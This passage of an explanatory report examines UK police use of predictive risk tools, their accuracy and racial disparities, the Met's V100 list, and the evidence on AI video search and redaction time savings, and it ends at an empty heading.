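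The researchers took 274,811 people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015, then looked for convictions for serious violence over the next nine years. They found that 4.2 per cent of the group had been convicted of such an offence. They counted murder and other non-sexual offences that caused death or serious harm, but excluded driving offences.

The researchers combined records from probation, prisons and the Police National Computer with data from Greater Manchester Police and West Midlands Police. The local police data included dropped charges and incidents that led to no charge, but covered only about 8 per cent of the group. The researchers selected 40 of more than 1,500 variables for their main models. They preferred an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate effects for each variable and for some combinations of variables, so that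 a person can see what contributed to a score.

Such a model gives each person a probability of violence, and someone must choose the cut-off for "high risk". A lower cut-off catches more of the people who will be violent (higher recall), but usually a larger share of the people it flags will not be (lower precision). The researchers summarised this trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score the share of people in the group who will be violent.

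| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Same measure for random guessing | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Precision on new cases | 18% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy on new cases | 93.5% | 94.7% |

The precision and accuracy figures use a cut-off consistent with the Probation Service's current tool. Setchi and colleagues described the precision as roughly one in five for men and one in 15 for women. The description overstates the precision for women, since 4.5 per cent is about one in 22. However, they had few women to test the model on.

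The model's high accuracy figures mean very little. Predicting that no man would commit serious violence would be right 95.5 per cent of the time, two percentage points better than the model, but would identify none of the men who did. The published figures for the data used to build the model imply that it identified only about one in six of them.

All the new models outperformed the current score by similar amounts, and adding local police data to the full model did not improve it. A separate model for men that used only local police data did about as well as one using every source, though with a wide margin of error. Setchi and colleagues therefore encouraged police forces to consider building their own predictors for people with convictions. They also recommended that the Probation Service's future scores include violence in prison, because men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff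 were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The study did not immediately change anyone's supervision, but its recommendations could affect how officials score people in future.

### Why rare crimes produce so many false positives

Serious violence is uncommon even among people with criminal records, and murder is far rarer, so even a tool that seems very good will have low precision. Suppose police screen 60,000 people, about as many as the Met screens each month for the V100, and 60 of them will commit a grave offence. Suppose also that the tool flags 90 per cent of those 60 and 5 per cent of everyone else.

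| | Will commit a grave offence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 2,997 | 3,051 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 56,943 | 56,949 |
| Total | 60 | 59,940 | 60,000 |

Only 54 of the 3,051 flags are correct, a precision of 1.8 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the tool would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless people, instead of one in 20. If the offence were ten times as common, the same tool would have a precision of about 15 per cent.

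Still, a person on the list is about 18 times as likely to commit the offence as someone picked at random. That could justify a quick and harmless response, such as checking whether an officer has overlooked an old report, but not searching 3,051 homes, because 2,997 of them would belong to people who were not going to commit the offence.

### Comparing tools with unaided officers

Supporters of these tools argue that critics hold them to the wrong standard. Custody and probation officers already have to judge who is dangerous, and they make mistakes too. A tool with many false positives could still be an improvement if officers would wrongly flag more people without it.

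To test this, Durham had its custody officers record their own forecasts from September 2016, and hid HART's forecasts from them at least in the early weeks. In the first 888 cases that Urwin analysed, officers rated 6 per cent of suspects high risk, compared with 15 per cent for HART. They agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk forecasts.

Thompson reported that, two years after the last of these forecasts, HART had proved right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. HART's low-risk forecasts were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 66.5 per cent for the officers'. The overall figures somewhat understate HART's performance, because they count every mistake equally and the developers had deliberately accepted more of the less dangerous ones. Even so, the overall gain over officers was small for a tool that the force found too demanding to maintain.

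Barnes also argued that HART was more consistent than officers, because it applied the same rules to every suspect while officers weigh the same facts differently. An officer would also need decades to see as many cases as HART had learned from. But a tool with bad rules repeats the same mistakes across the whole force, while individual officers' errors may partly cancel out.

Evidence from outside policing is stronger. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than professional judgement alone. But many of these tools are simple checklists, so the research supports systematic assessment more than machine learning. Police tools have the added difficulty that they often rely on emergency calls, chance encounters and accusations that never led to a conviction.

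None of this shows what happens when officers use the software alongside their own judgement, as forces say they do. An officer might ignore a correct warning or defer to a wrong one. A fair test would compare the decisions of officers who see the forecasts with those of officers who don't, and then record what the suspects go on to do.

Bristol's experience suggests that a tool can also be accurate without telling staff anything new. Avon and Somerset Police built models to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The former head of the joint council and police team told Wilding and Burgess that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores. The force later stopped using Bristol City Council's data because it wanted the models to cover four other council areas and could not get the same information from them. Staff then noticed that children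 they considered vulnerable were missing from the results, and the council had stopped using the models by June 2023. Independent reviewers wanted to test the models but could not find the source code or a list of the variables.

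## Do predictive policing tools discriminate?

Predictive policing tools can treat ethnic groups unequally even when their developers leave ethnicity out of the data. This can happen in three ways. Police records may cover some groups' crimes more fully than others'. Officers may record more crime in the places where predictions lead them to patrol, creating a feedback loop. And a tool whose flags are correct equally often for two groups may still wrongly flag a far larger share of the innocent people in one of them. The British evidence shows that policing falls unequally on ethnic groups, but not how much the software adds to that inequality.

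Police and researchers use "disproportionality" to mean that a group's share of police attention exceeds its share of some comparison population. In the year ending March 2023, police stopped and searched 24.5 of every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 of every 1,000 white people, according to Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025). The rate for Black residents was therefore about four times the rate for white residents. The ratio could be quite different among people whom victims had accused of a crime, so readers need to know the comparison population to interpret a claim of disproportionality.

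### Biased records

A crime enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it, and an officer then records it under a particular offence. In its equality assessment for the V100, the Metropolitan Police accepts that each of these steps can go wrong. Victims stay silent out of shame or fear of reprisal, and officers may be indifferent to some crimes. Witnesses may decide whether to call the police partly because of the race of the people involved, which the force says it cannot control for.

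Under-reporting can leave an area with too little policing. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A map of recorded crime will show the first as twice as dangerous. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how Akpinar and others tested this on artificial crime data for Bogotá, Colombia. They removed crimes from each district according to how often its victims go to the police, then ran both a simple moving average and a self-exciting point process on what remained. Both methods predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true level of crime.

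Officers can also bias the records by treating an incident as more or less serious than it was. Brantingham simulated this by removing or adding between 2 and 20 per cent of the crimes in a dataset. Removing crimes noticeably changed the model's estimates only when the share was large, while adding them did so from 10 per cent. A few prejudiced officers might make little difference to a crime map. But he measured changes in the model's parameters, and a small change could still move a patrol from one street to another if the two streets had similar scores.

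Leaving out ethnicity does not solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. Durham's use of postcodes was one example. Another is the knife crime model at Essex Police, which Amnesty International UK criticised for using data on people's associates, mental health and drug use. If police have stopped and questioned one group of young men more often, they will know more about their friends, and the model will find more links between them.

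### Feedback loops

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in A and 40 in B. The force has ten patrols. Each patrol finds two cases of drug possession a month wherever it works, and nobody else reports any.

If the force sends all ten patrols to the area with more offences on record, they find 20 cases a month in A and none in B. After a year, A has 300 recorded offences and B still has 40. If the force instead divides the patrols in proportion to the records, A gets six and B gets four, and the original 60:40 split in the records continues indefinitely, even though the two areas are identical.

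Burglary works differently, because victims usually report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. If victims report 20 burglaries a month in each area, the early difference fades, even if every patrol goes to A.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Drug possession after a year, all patrols in the higher-ranked area | 300 | 40 | 88% |
| Drug possession after a year, patrols in proportion to records | 204 | 136 | 60% |
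| Burglary after a year, wherever the patrols go | 300 | 280 | 52% |

If the patrols also deter burglars, reports in A will fall and the software will send the patrols elsewhere. She and her colleagues call this a balancing loop, as opposed to a reinforcing loop, which pushes a system further in one direction. But using reported crime does not correct for unequal reporting. If victims in B seldom call the police, B will still look safer than it is.

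Many crime categories mix offences that victims report with offences that police discover. Knife crime, for example, includes knifepoint robberies, which victims can report, and knife carrying, which police usually discover by searching people. The Leeds researchers used weapons possession as a proxy for knife crime, so their measure is more exposed to a feedback loop than a count of stabbings and robberies would be.

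In March 2022 a House of Lords committee warned that predictive tools could create a "vicious circle" by using historic arrest data to send patrols to low-income areas that police already watched heavily. The government largely rejected the committee's findings that July, citing "a comprehensive network of checks and balances", according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. The warning applies most strongly to tools that learn from arrests, whereas Kent's software used crime reports, many of which would have come from victims.

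Most of the evidence for these loops comes from simulations. The best-known, by Lum and Isaac in 2016, used drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that the software would keep sending police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. The loop should be strongest for drug crime. In 2022 Chapman and others simulated PredPol on three datasets, including real crime data from Kent and artificial crimes scattered at random. Clearer hotspots formed within 48 simulated days, even in the random data. When the researchers stopped feeding new detections back into the random data, no hotspots formed.

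In the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, Brantingham, Mohler and others found that the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when police used the software's predictions and days when they used analysts' predictions. But this comparison would miss any bias that the software and the analysts shared, and the researchers did not examine what happens after years of patrols have shaped the data.

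#### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues examined whether ordinary hotspot policing has the same problem. They used about 207,000 crime records from Baltimore, a segregated American city whose police began using predictive software around 2018. They compared a simplified version of PredPol with two hotspot maps, which spread each past crime over its surroundings and added up the results. One map used only the previous month's crimes, and the other used all crimes since January 2018.

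Each simulated day, the chosen method placed 40 or 400 officers around the city. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, and two had a 75 per cent chance between them. The simulation added detected crimes to the records. In half of the set-ups, it also added a random 40 per cent of all crimes, to represent reports from the public. The method then used the updated records to place officers the next day. The researchers ran the simulation for 300 days from January 2019, using either all crimes or aggravated assaults alone. They ran each of the eight combinations of officer numbers, public reporting and crime type 20 times.

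On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight set-ups. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five set-ups when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But its results tended to get worse during the simulation. The table gives the number of set-ups, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew.

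| | PredPol | One-month hotspot map | Long-term hotspot map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day, the long-term hotspot map was the most accurate method in six set-ups. A force could therefore have good reason to choose PredPol after a month-long test but regret it a few years later.

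The direction of the bias also depended on the training data. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it was trained on aggravated assaults. When it was trained on all crimes, it moved them towards white neighbourhoods in most set-ups, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

These results have serious limits. Semsar and colleagues had to treat Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime that happened, so their measure of true crime included any bias in those records. They assumed that every offence was equally likely to be reported in every neighbourhood, which leaves out the unequal reporting found in Bogotá. Their simulated patrols also had no deterrent effect. Eight set-ups on one city's data are too few to rank the methods for use elsewhere, especially in Britain, where cities are segregated differently.

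The simulation suggests that sophisticated software is not the only cause of feedback loops. The Home Office's knife crime map counts past offences, much as a hotspot map does. A force that used that map instead of predictive software to plan patrols could still record crime mainly where it already looked for it. Leaving out offences discovered by patrols would weaken the loop. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places would also weaken it, and would show what the map was missing.

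### Unequal error rates

Even with perfect records, a tool can treat innocent people in two groups differently. Comparing the groups requires two measures besides precision. Among people who will not offend, the false positive rate is the share the tool flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of future offenders it fails to flag.

Let p be the share of a group who will offend, PPV the precision (its technical name is positive predictive value), and FNR the miss rate. Correct flags then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who will not offend, gives the false positive rate:

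FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups offend at different rates, and a tool has the same precision and the same miss rate for both, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any tool, and to any officer making the same judgement unaided.

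Suppose that 30 per cent of group X and 10 per cent of group Y will offend, and that the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both groups.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will offend | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 120/700, or 17% | 40/900, or 4% |

In both groups, six out of ten flags are correct. But an innocent member of X is almost four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of Y.

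The force could remove that difference by flagging fewer people in X. If precision stayed at 0.6, correct flags in X would have to fall from 180 to about 47, and the force would miss 84 per cent of X's offenders. Victims of the offenders it no longer flagged would lose protection that victims of Y's offenders kept. Alternatively, the force could flag more people in Y until 17 per cent of the innocent people there were on the list. If none of the extra people flagged were offenders, only 28 per cent of the flags in Y would be correct, and about 114 more innocent people would be under suspicion.

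Other definitions of fairness conflict in the same way. She and her colleagues describe demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group's actual offenders. The tool in the example meets equal opportunity because it flags 60 per cent of offenders in both groups, but it fails demographic parity because it flags 30 per cent of X and 10 per cent of Y.

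A force therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and its decision should depend on what happens to the people it flags. If officers will search their homes, the false positive rate matters most, because false positives lead to searches of innocent people's homes. If the list decides whose victims get extra protection, the miss rate matters more. A better tool would reduce every kind of error and make the choice easier, but tools that predict serious violence are nowhere near accurate enough to remove the need for it.

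The calculation also treats the offending rates as known, but police can measure only the offending they find out about. If officers catch a larger share of X's offenders than of Y's, some people in Y who are counted as wrongly flagged did offend but were not caught. The tool will then look less precise for Y than it is, and X's offending rate will look higher relative to Y's than it is. A force cannot detect this from its own records and would need other evidence, such as a survey of victims.

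### What campaigners have found

*Automated Racism*, a report published by Amnesty International UK in February 2025, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three quarters of those in the UK, had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones. The report also examined several forces in detail. It drew on official figures for stop and search and the use of force, interviews, and the views of people in the areas concerned, including those of a discussion group in Essex.

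Liberty's earlier survey, *Policing by Machine* (2019), counted 14 forces that used predictive tools or planned to. Liberty and Amnesty may have defined the tools differently, so the increase is not a reliable measure of growth. Amnesty's place-based category covered any geographic "profiling, or risk prediction tools", so some of the 32 forces may have used little more than a hotspot map.

Amnesty's central claim is that the tools "supercharge racism" by learning from discriminatory records and sending police back to the same communities. Its evidence that the tools learn from discriminatory records is strong. In 2024 West Midlands Police stopped and searched 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people. The Met began using a predictive method in the London borough of Lambeth in September 2020. Between December 2020 and October 2021, officers there stopped Black people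 more than four times as often as white people. Four in five of the stops led to no further action.

Its evidence that the software made matters worse is weaker. The ratio was about 4.5 in the West Midlands, a little over four in Lambeth, 3.3 in neighbouring Southwark and almost three in Essex. The national ratio was 4.2, though for a different year, so the places with predictive tools were not clearly worse than the country as a whole. This does not show that the tools are harmless, because most forces had used one and so contributed to the national figure. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how stops changed after a force adopted a tool with how they changed over the same period in similar areas that never had one.

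Amnesty also reported that the West Midlands knife crime and violence tools were wrong eight times out of ten. This error rate is a reason to doubt the tools' value, but it is evidence of discrimination only if the errors affected some neighbourhoods more than others.

Its findings on person-based tools are more worrying. Greater Manchester Police's XCalibre database included people officers merely perceived to have gang links, and the force tried to exclude some of them from a cultural event. The Met's Violence Harm Assessment can profile people who have never committed an offence. In such cases the data consist of the police's own suspicions, and there may be no victim's report to check them against.

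The National Police Chiefs' Council defended hotspot policing in its reply to Amnesty. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the public would expect police to concentrate on "areas with the most reported crime", and called targeted patrols "the bedrock of community policing". The spokesperson acknowledged the harm that stop and search can do, "particularly on black people", and said that forces had to explain or reform any disproportionality in their use of powers. This is a reasonable defence of patrols based on victims' reports, but it does not address the complaint about databases of people whom the police merely suspect.

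#### Ban or regulate

Amnesty wants the government to ban all predictive policing. So does Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation whose *End Pre-Crime* campaign argues that people have a right to be "presumed innocent, not predicted guilty". The group also wants a moratorium on any police technology that amplifies oppression, and in 2026 it was asking supporters to lobby their local councillors for a ban.

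Liberty calls these algorithms discriminatory too, but its 2026 campaign asks for limits on police AI in general:

- openness about which tools police use
- binding rules on the data that go into them
- independent testing before and during use, and a ban on tools that prove unsafe or discriminatory
- a named person who is accountable for each decision
- training for the officers who use them
- a record of how each decision was reached
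- a right for anyone affected to know and to challenge the decision
- an independent regulator to enforce all of this

In their reply to Amnesty, the chiefs addressed some of the same points, saying that forces develop new technology in line with the service's guidance on data ethics. PoliceAI's planned public register would also partly meet Liberty's first demand. However, guidance and a register are much weaker than binding rules and a regulator.

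Liberty's approach is more practical for place-based tools. A ban on prediction would probably leave ordinary hotspot maps in use, and the Baltimore results suggest that these have similar faults. But a ban on discriminatory tools needs a definition of discrimination. A tool can pass a test of equal precision and fail a test of equal false positive rates, so whoever writes the test will have to choose between them. The case for a ban is much stronger for tools that score people on police suspicion alone.

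### The V100 as a hard case

The V100 avoids the worst of these problems because it ranks men on crime reports rather than officers' suspicions. But the list is far from representative of London. It contained 466 people on 24 October 2025, according to figures the Metropolitan Police released under freedom of information law.

| Recorded ethnicity | People on the V100 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 185 | 39.7% |
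| White | 170 | 36.5% |
| Asian | 80 | 17.2% |
| Arabic | 10 | 2.1% |
| South-east Asian | 4 | 0.9% |
| Unknown | 17 | 3.6% |

In the 2021 census, about 13.5 per cent of Londoners described themselves as Black and 54 per cent as white. Black people's share of the V100 is therefore about three times their share of the population. The comparison is rough, because the V100 contains only adult men and the police may not record ethnicity as the men themselves would.

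The Met expected this, writing in its October 2024 equality assessment that Black people are over-represented among suspects in police data and would be on the V100 too. It "accepts" this impact on the grounds that the selection uses only a man's age, sex and the offences reported against him. It also saw no clear reason why the top 100 should differ in ethnicity from the tens of thousands of men ranked below them, so it concluded that the ranking should not make the disparity worse.

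Nobody can check that conclusion from the October figures, because they do not cover the wider pool of suspects. The conclusion could also plausibly be wrong. If officers tended to record the same assault as a more serious offence when the suspect was Black, that small difference in recording would add hundreds of points on the Cambridge index, and Black men would be more common at the top of the ranking than in the middle.

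#### The Met's argument

The Metropolitan Police's main defence, given in its data protection assessment, is that victims and witnesses name non-white suspects more often than white ones, relative to their shares of London's population, and that this "is not a police-generated decision". The force argued that it could equalise the figures only by discounting what victims say, which would reduce police protection for the victims of minority suspects. Many of those victims probably belong to minorities themselves, since most of the offences are domestic, but the argument applies whatever their ethnicity.

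Part of this is right. If a woman reports that a man has raped her, the police should not take her less seriously because other women have accused many men from his ethnic group. A quota for each group would make them do that. It would also mean investigating some less dangerous white men before more dangerous Black men, purely to improve the statistics.

But the Met has options that don't involve discounting a victim's claim because of her attacker's ethnicity. It could check whether officers record similar incidents in the same way for suspects of different ethnicities. It could make it easier to report men whose victims rarely come forward. If the least reliable allegations fell mostly on one group, it could also require stronger evidence before tasking any man, whatever his ethnicity.

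The argument also assumes that accusations from the public are free of bias, but the Met accepts in its equality assessment that prejudice can influence which crimes witnesses report. Even when a victim names the suspect, officers decide how to record the offence.

Being on the list can also generate new allegations. If a man's custody photograph matches an image from another investigation, he becomes a suspect in that case too. If that case involves a violent offence against a woman, it could add to his score. A man ranked 101st who had committed the same offence might never come under suspicion for it. Catching a rapist this way is good, but it is still a feedback loop, though a much weaker one than in the drugs example. It means that the scores do not depend solely on what the public reports.

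"Achilles heel" arrests raise a similar problem. They are often for drugs or weapons offences, which police find by searching. These offences do not count towards the V100 score, but they go on a man's record, where a future model might treat them as a sign of danger. If Black men are over-represented on the V100, the extra searches will also add to their over-representation in drug and weapons records.

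#### The missing test

The Met could test its argument by checking whether allegations against highly ranked men are equally reliable for each ethnic group. It promised a similar test in its data protection assessment, where it rated the impact of disproportionate enforcement as low and said the equality assessment would test the ranking against court convictions for offences of the same seriousness. The equality assessment contains no such test. It refers to a December 2024 analysis of the V100 by ethnicity, but the published version does not include the results.

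Others had asked for similar work at the start. In May 2023 the Black Police Association raised concerns about disproportionality in some boroughs and asked what the Met would do about it. That summer the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the Mayor, supported the idea but recommended an independent evaluation and actively measuring any algorithmic bias. According to the Met's record of a meeting that September, Liberty offered no opinion when consulted, saying the work fell outside its remit.

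Convictions would be an imperfect test. Men on the V100 are investigated more, which probably raises their conviction rate, and many guilty men never reach court. The Met could reduce the first problem by applying the ranking to records from before June 2023, when detectives did not yet have the list. Similar conviction rates across ethnic groups among the men near the top would support the claim that the list reflects real differences in offending. A much lower rate for Black men would suggest that the ranking overstates the danger they pose, although biases among prosecutors and juries could also affect the rates.

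The Met also plans to monitor the ethnicity of everyone in the ranking, the men it assigns for investigation, and those it removes from the top 100. The last group deserves particular attention because it would show whether officers gave white suspects the benefit of the doubt more often.

The need for these checks will grow if the list expands. The Metropolitan Police said, in reply to another freedom of information request, that the V100 used crime reports from its own area and the City of London, and that the force was working to add reports from other forces. Those forces may record similar offences differently, and victims in their areas may be more or less willing to come forward. A national V1000 would combine reports with these differences in one ranking, so a man's place in it could depend partly on which force took the report.

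## How does AI video search work, and how much time does it save?

AI video search turns recorded footage into an index of the people and vehicles in it, so an officer can watch a short list of clips instead of the whole recording. It normally starts from a crime that has already happened, so it involves less guesswork than the predictive tools. It probably saves time in large investigations, but no published test supports the claim that it finds suspects 60 per cent faster, and police have said very little about what it misses.

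### From footage to clips

Suppose a man in a red jacket robs a shop at nine in the evening, and detectives want to know where he came from and where he went. They first collect footage from nearby cameras, doorbells and phones. In London this often means visiting each place in person and sometimes taking the footage away on a CD, as Rowley complained in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*.

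The software first converts the recordings from different camera makers' formats into ordinary images. At 12 images a second, an hour of video contains 43,200 images, so some systems analyse only a sample. The cameras' clocks may also show different times. If one is half an hour fast, footage of the robber may fall outside the period the detectives search.

A detection model then locates people and vehicles in each image. It learned to do this from pictures in which humans had marked the objects. The model draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A man half hidden behind a bus on a dark street may score too low. A lower threshold would keep him, but it would also keep shadows and shop dummies mistaken for people.

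The software then links the boxes across images into tracks, using their position, movement and appearance. Ideally, each track follows one person across the camera's view. But when the robber and a passer-by cross paths, the robber's track can switch to the passer-by.

The software then describes each track. Some systems choose labels from a fixed list, such as "red top" or "carrying a bag". Others use a model trained on captioned pictures, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers. A picture and a phrase that fits it get similar lists, so an officer can type "man in a red jacket with a rucksack" even if nobody created a category for that. A common measure of the similarity between a query q and an image v is:

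similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), an image at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and an image at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first appears higher in the results. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that the man is the robber. Street lighting can make red look brown, many cameras record no colour at night, and a robber can take his jacket off.

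Finally, the software stores every description in an index with its camera and time. Building the index is slow, but it only has to happen once. Each search then takes seconds, because the software compares descriptions instead of going through the video again. The officer can limit a search to certain cameras and hours, or submit a still of the robber to find similar-looking people elsewhere. The officer then watches the clips and decides which ones show the robber.

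### Missed clips

An officer can reject a wrong clip in a few seconds, but cannot correct the software when it leaves out a right one. Small losses at each step also add up. Suppose the robber appears on camera 20 times. The software detects him in 90 per cent of these appearances, tracks him properly in 90 per cent of those, and ranks 80 per cent of the remainder high enough for the officer to see. The officer then sees about 65 per cent of the appearances (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 13 out of 20.

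If the officer watches 100 clips to find those 13, the precision is only 13 per cent. At 20 seconds each, the 87 wrong clips waste about half an hour. The seven missing appearances could matter much more. One might show an accomplice, or where the robber threw away a knife. Another might show that the arrested man was elsewhere at the time. If the officer accepts a wrong clip, an innocent man can come under suspicion, and he can remain a suspect if the search misses the clip that would clear him.

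People miss things too, especially after hours of watching footage at double speed. To compare AI search with manual viewing, researchers could take a closed case in which several officers had gone through all the footage, then count how many of the known appearances each method finds and time how long it takes. Without the count, they couldn't tell whether a faster search was also less thorough.

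### Where video search becomes facial recognition

Video search software uses facial recognition when it measures a face and compares it with other faces, but not when it searches for clothing, such as a red jacket. Police may compare the face with custody photographs to identify the person, or with other faces in the same footage to follow the person from camera to camera. Both uses rely on the same technique, although the second does not tell police who the person is.

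One product may search both by face and by general appearance, such as clothing. Forensic Focus' *CCTV Review Under Pressure* (2026), a supplier's presentation, promotes software that combines face search, vehicle search, number-plate reading and redaction. A force that buys such a product to search by clothing will also own a facial recognition tool, and only the force's own settings and policies will determine whether officers use it. Searches by general appearance can also overlap with biometrics, because comparing whole-body images can draw on build, skin colour or a visible face. A system that accepts free text may also let officers search by ethnicity.

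Horton (2026) reported in *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing* that new tools would help forces "identify suspects" in CCTV, doorbell and phone footage submitted by the public. That could mean finding the right clip or naming the person in it, and the government's description of its plans does not make clear which it wants.

Naming the person is often the harder part. The New Statesman (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in the year to March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of the identifications, and people made the other 80 per cent. The figures came from a freedom of information request by the founder of the Met's "super recogniser" unit, whose officers have an exceptional memory for faces. He asked why the force was spending money on technology and not on staff. The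 figures do not show which method is better, because they do not include how many images each was tried on.

If video search produces many more images of unnamed suspects, forces will have a stronger reason to run them through facial recognition. An officer who picks a clip of the wrong man could then submit that man's face to facial recognition, which might return a convincing match. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes a 2026 research report that called for more study of this "chaining" of AI systems. The report also called for independent national evaluation of police AI other than facial recognition.

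### The 60 per cent claim for search

The claim comes from Marsh's interview. McCaffrey wrote that police were already fast-tracking the system because of it, but neither he nor Biometric Update named the product, the two forces testing it or the method it had outperformed. No evaluation containing the figure appears to be public.

The 60 per cent figure is ambiguous. If it means that a search takes 60 per cent less time, a ten-hour search now takes four hours. If it means that officers get through footage at a 60 per cent higher speed, the same search takes six and a quarter hours. Either way, the percentage saving on a whole investigation would be smaller. Suppose detectives spend ten hours collecting and converting footage and 20 hours watching it. Cutting the viewing time by 60 per cent would reduce the total from 30 hours to 18, a saving of 40 per cent.

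The College of Policing has commissioned a study that could provide a better figure. The College's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (2026) describes the study, which covers three forces that use such tools to analyse footage and find people of interest. It subtracts the time needed to load footage from the time saved, which a simple comparison of viewing times would not do. But its stated aims do not include measuring how much relevant footage the software misses. The study began in January 2026 and was due to finish in April, so Marsh could not have been quoting its results, and none appear to have been published since.

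Forces have done some evaluations of their own. In a separate project on AI tools for digital investigations, the College of Policing noted that most of these evaluations suggested productivity gains, but that more robust evidence was needed to guide wider adoption.

#### Other figures for search

The Metropolitan Police has given the most detailed figures. Rowley said in his speech that video analytics had saved 454 officer days across 23 major investigations with more than 16,000 hours of CCTV (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 24 June 2026). That is about 20 officer days per investigation.

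At seven and a half hours a day, the time saved is roughly 3,400 hours. That is only about 21 per cent of the time it would take to watch all the footage at normal speed, but officers would probably have skipped and fast-forwarded through much of it. If the software saved 60 per cent of their time, they would otherwise have spent about 21 minutes on each hour of footage, which is plausible. The Met's figures are compatible with Marsh's claim but do not confirm it, because Rowley did not say how the force estimated the time the review would have taken without the software.

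Much larger savings are reported for individual cases. When it launched PoliceAI, the UK Government said that police had reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. The software company BriefCam reported in *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024) that Cumbria Police had found a kidnapping suspect in under an hour in a case with 1,200 hours of video. Neither account makes clear whether the time includes collecting and loading the footage.

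These cases are a poor guide to the average time saved, because governments and suppliers publicise the best ones. They do show that the software is most valuable when police urgently need to search a lot of video. One officer would need more than 100 shifts to watch 800 hours of video, which is too long when someone has been kidnapped. In such a case, finding the victim sooner could matter far more than saving staff time.

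### The 60 per cent claim for redaction

The Home Office's estimated time saving of up to 60 per cent applies to redacting faces, number plates and other sensitive details, not to finding suspects. *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing* (2025) gives the findings behind the estimate, from a review by the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office technology unit. The review covered the work of 16 forces and included demonstrations of six commercial products. On average, officers took nine hours to redact about an hour of video, so a 60 per cent saving would cut this to about 3.6 hours.

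The two claims therefore appear to be separate results, one concerning several redaction products in 16 forces and the other a single search system in two forces. Ministers also treat them separately. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter from the government's spokesman to other members of the House of Lords, applies the 60 per cent figure to redaction and mentions CCTV review as a future task for PoliceAI, without giving a figure for it.

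Search and redaction software both detect and track people, but redaction has to be more accurate than a search, which can succeed by finding the robber once in a ten-second clip. If a witness's face is visible for a fraction of a second, the redaction has failed, so an officer still has to check the video closely. This limits how much time the software can save. The reviewers found that the existing products involved a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

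### PoliceAI's plans for CCTV

The Home Office's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists software that identifies and classifies images among PoliceAI's first-year priorities, alongside CCTV analysis. PoliceAI's laboratory will test commercial and freely available models on British policing tasks, adjust them where necessary and let forces try them before using them in real cases. According to Science & Technology in Policing, the CCTV tools should help police find leads sooner.

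Each force, not the centre, will remain responsible for running the software its officers use from day to day and for deciding whether using a particular tool is ethical. A chief constable can learn from a laboratory test how often a product misses people in poor light, for example, but not whether the force should use it on footage of a protest.

No results from PoliceAI's CCTV work appear to be public yet. The centre's planned pilots cover digital evidence in general, and the government has not made clear how much of that will be video. The centre also plans a public register, which should describe each tool police use and may eventually show which product Marsh meant.

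The Home Office has not published a separate budget for CCTV analysis, but its factsheet explains why the January and June totals seemed inconsistent. The £115 million already included the 40 live facial recognition units, and another £26 million for a national facial recognition system brought the package to £141 million.

### Lowering the bar

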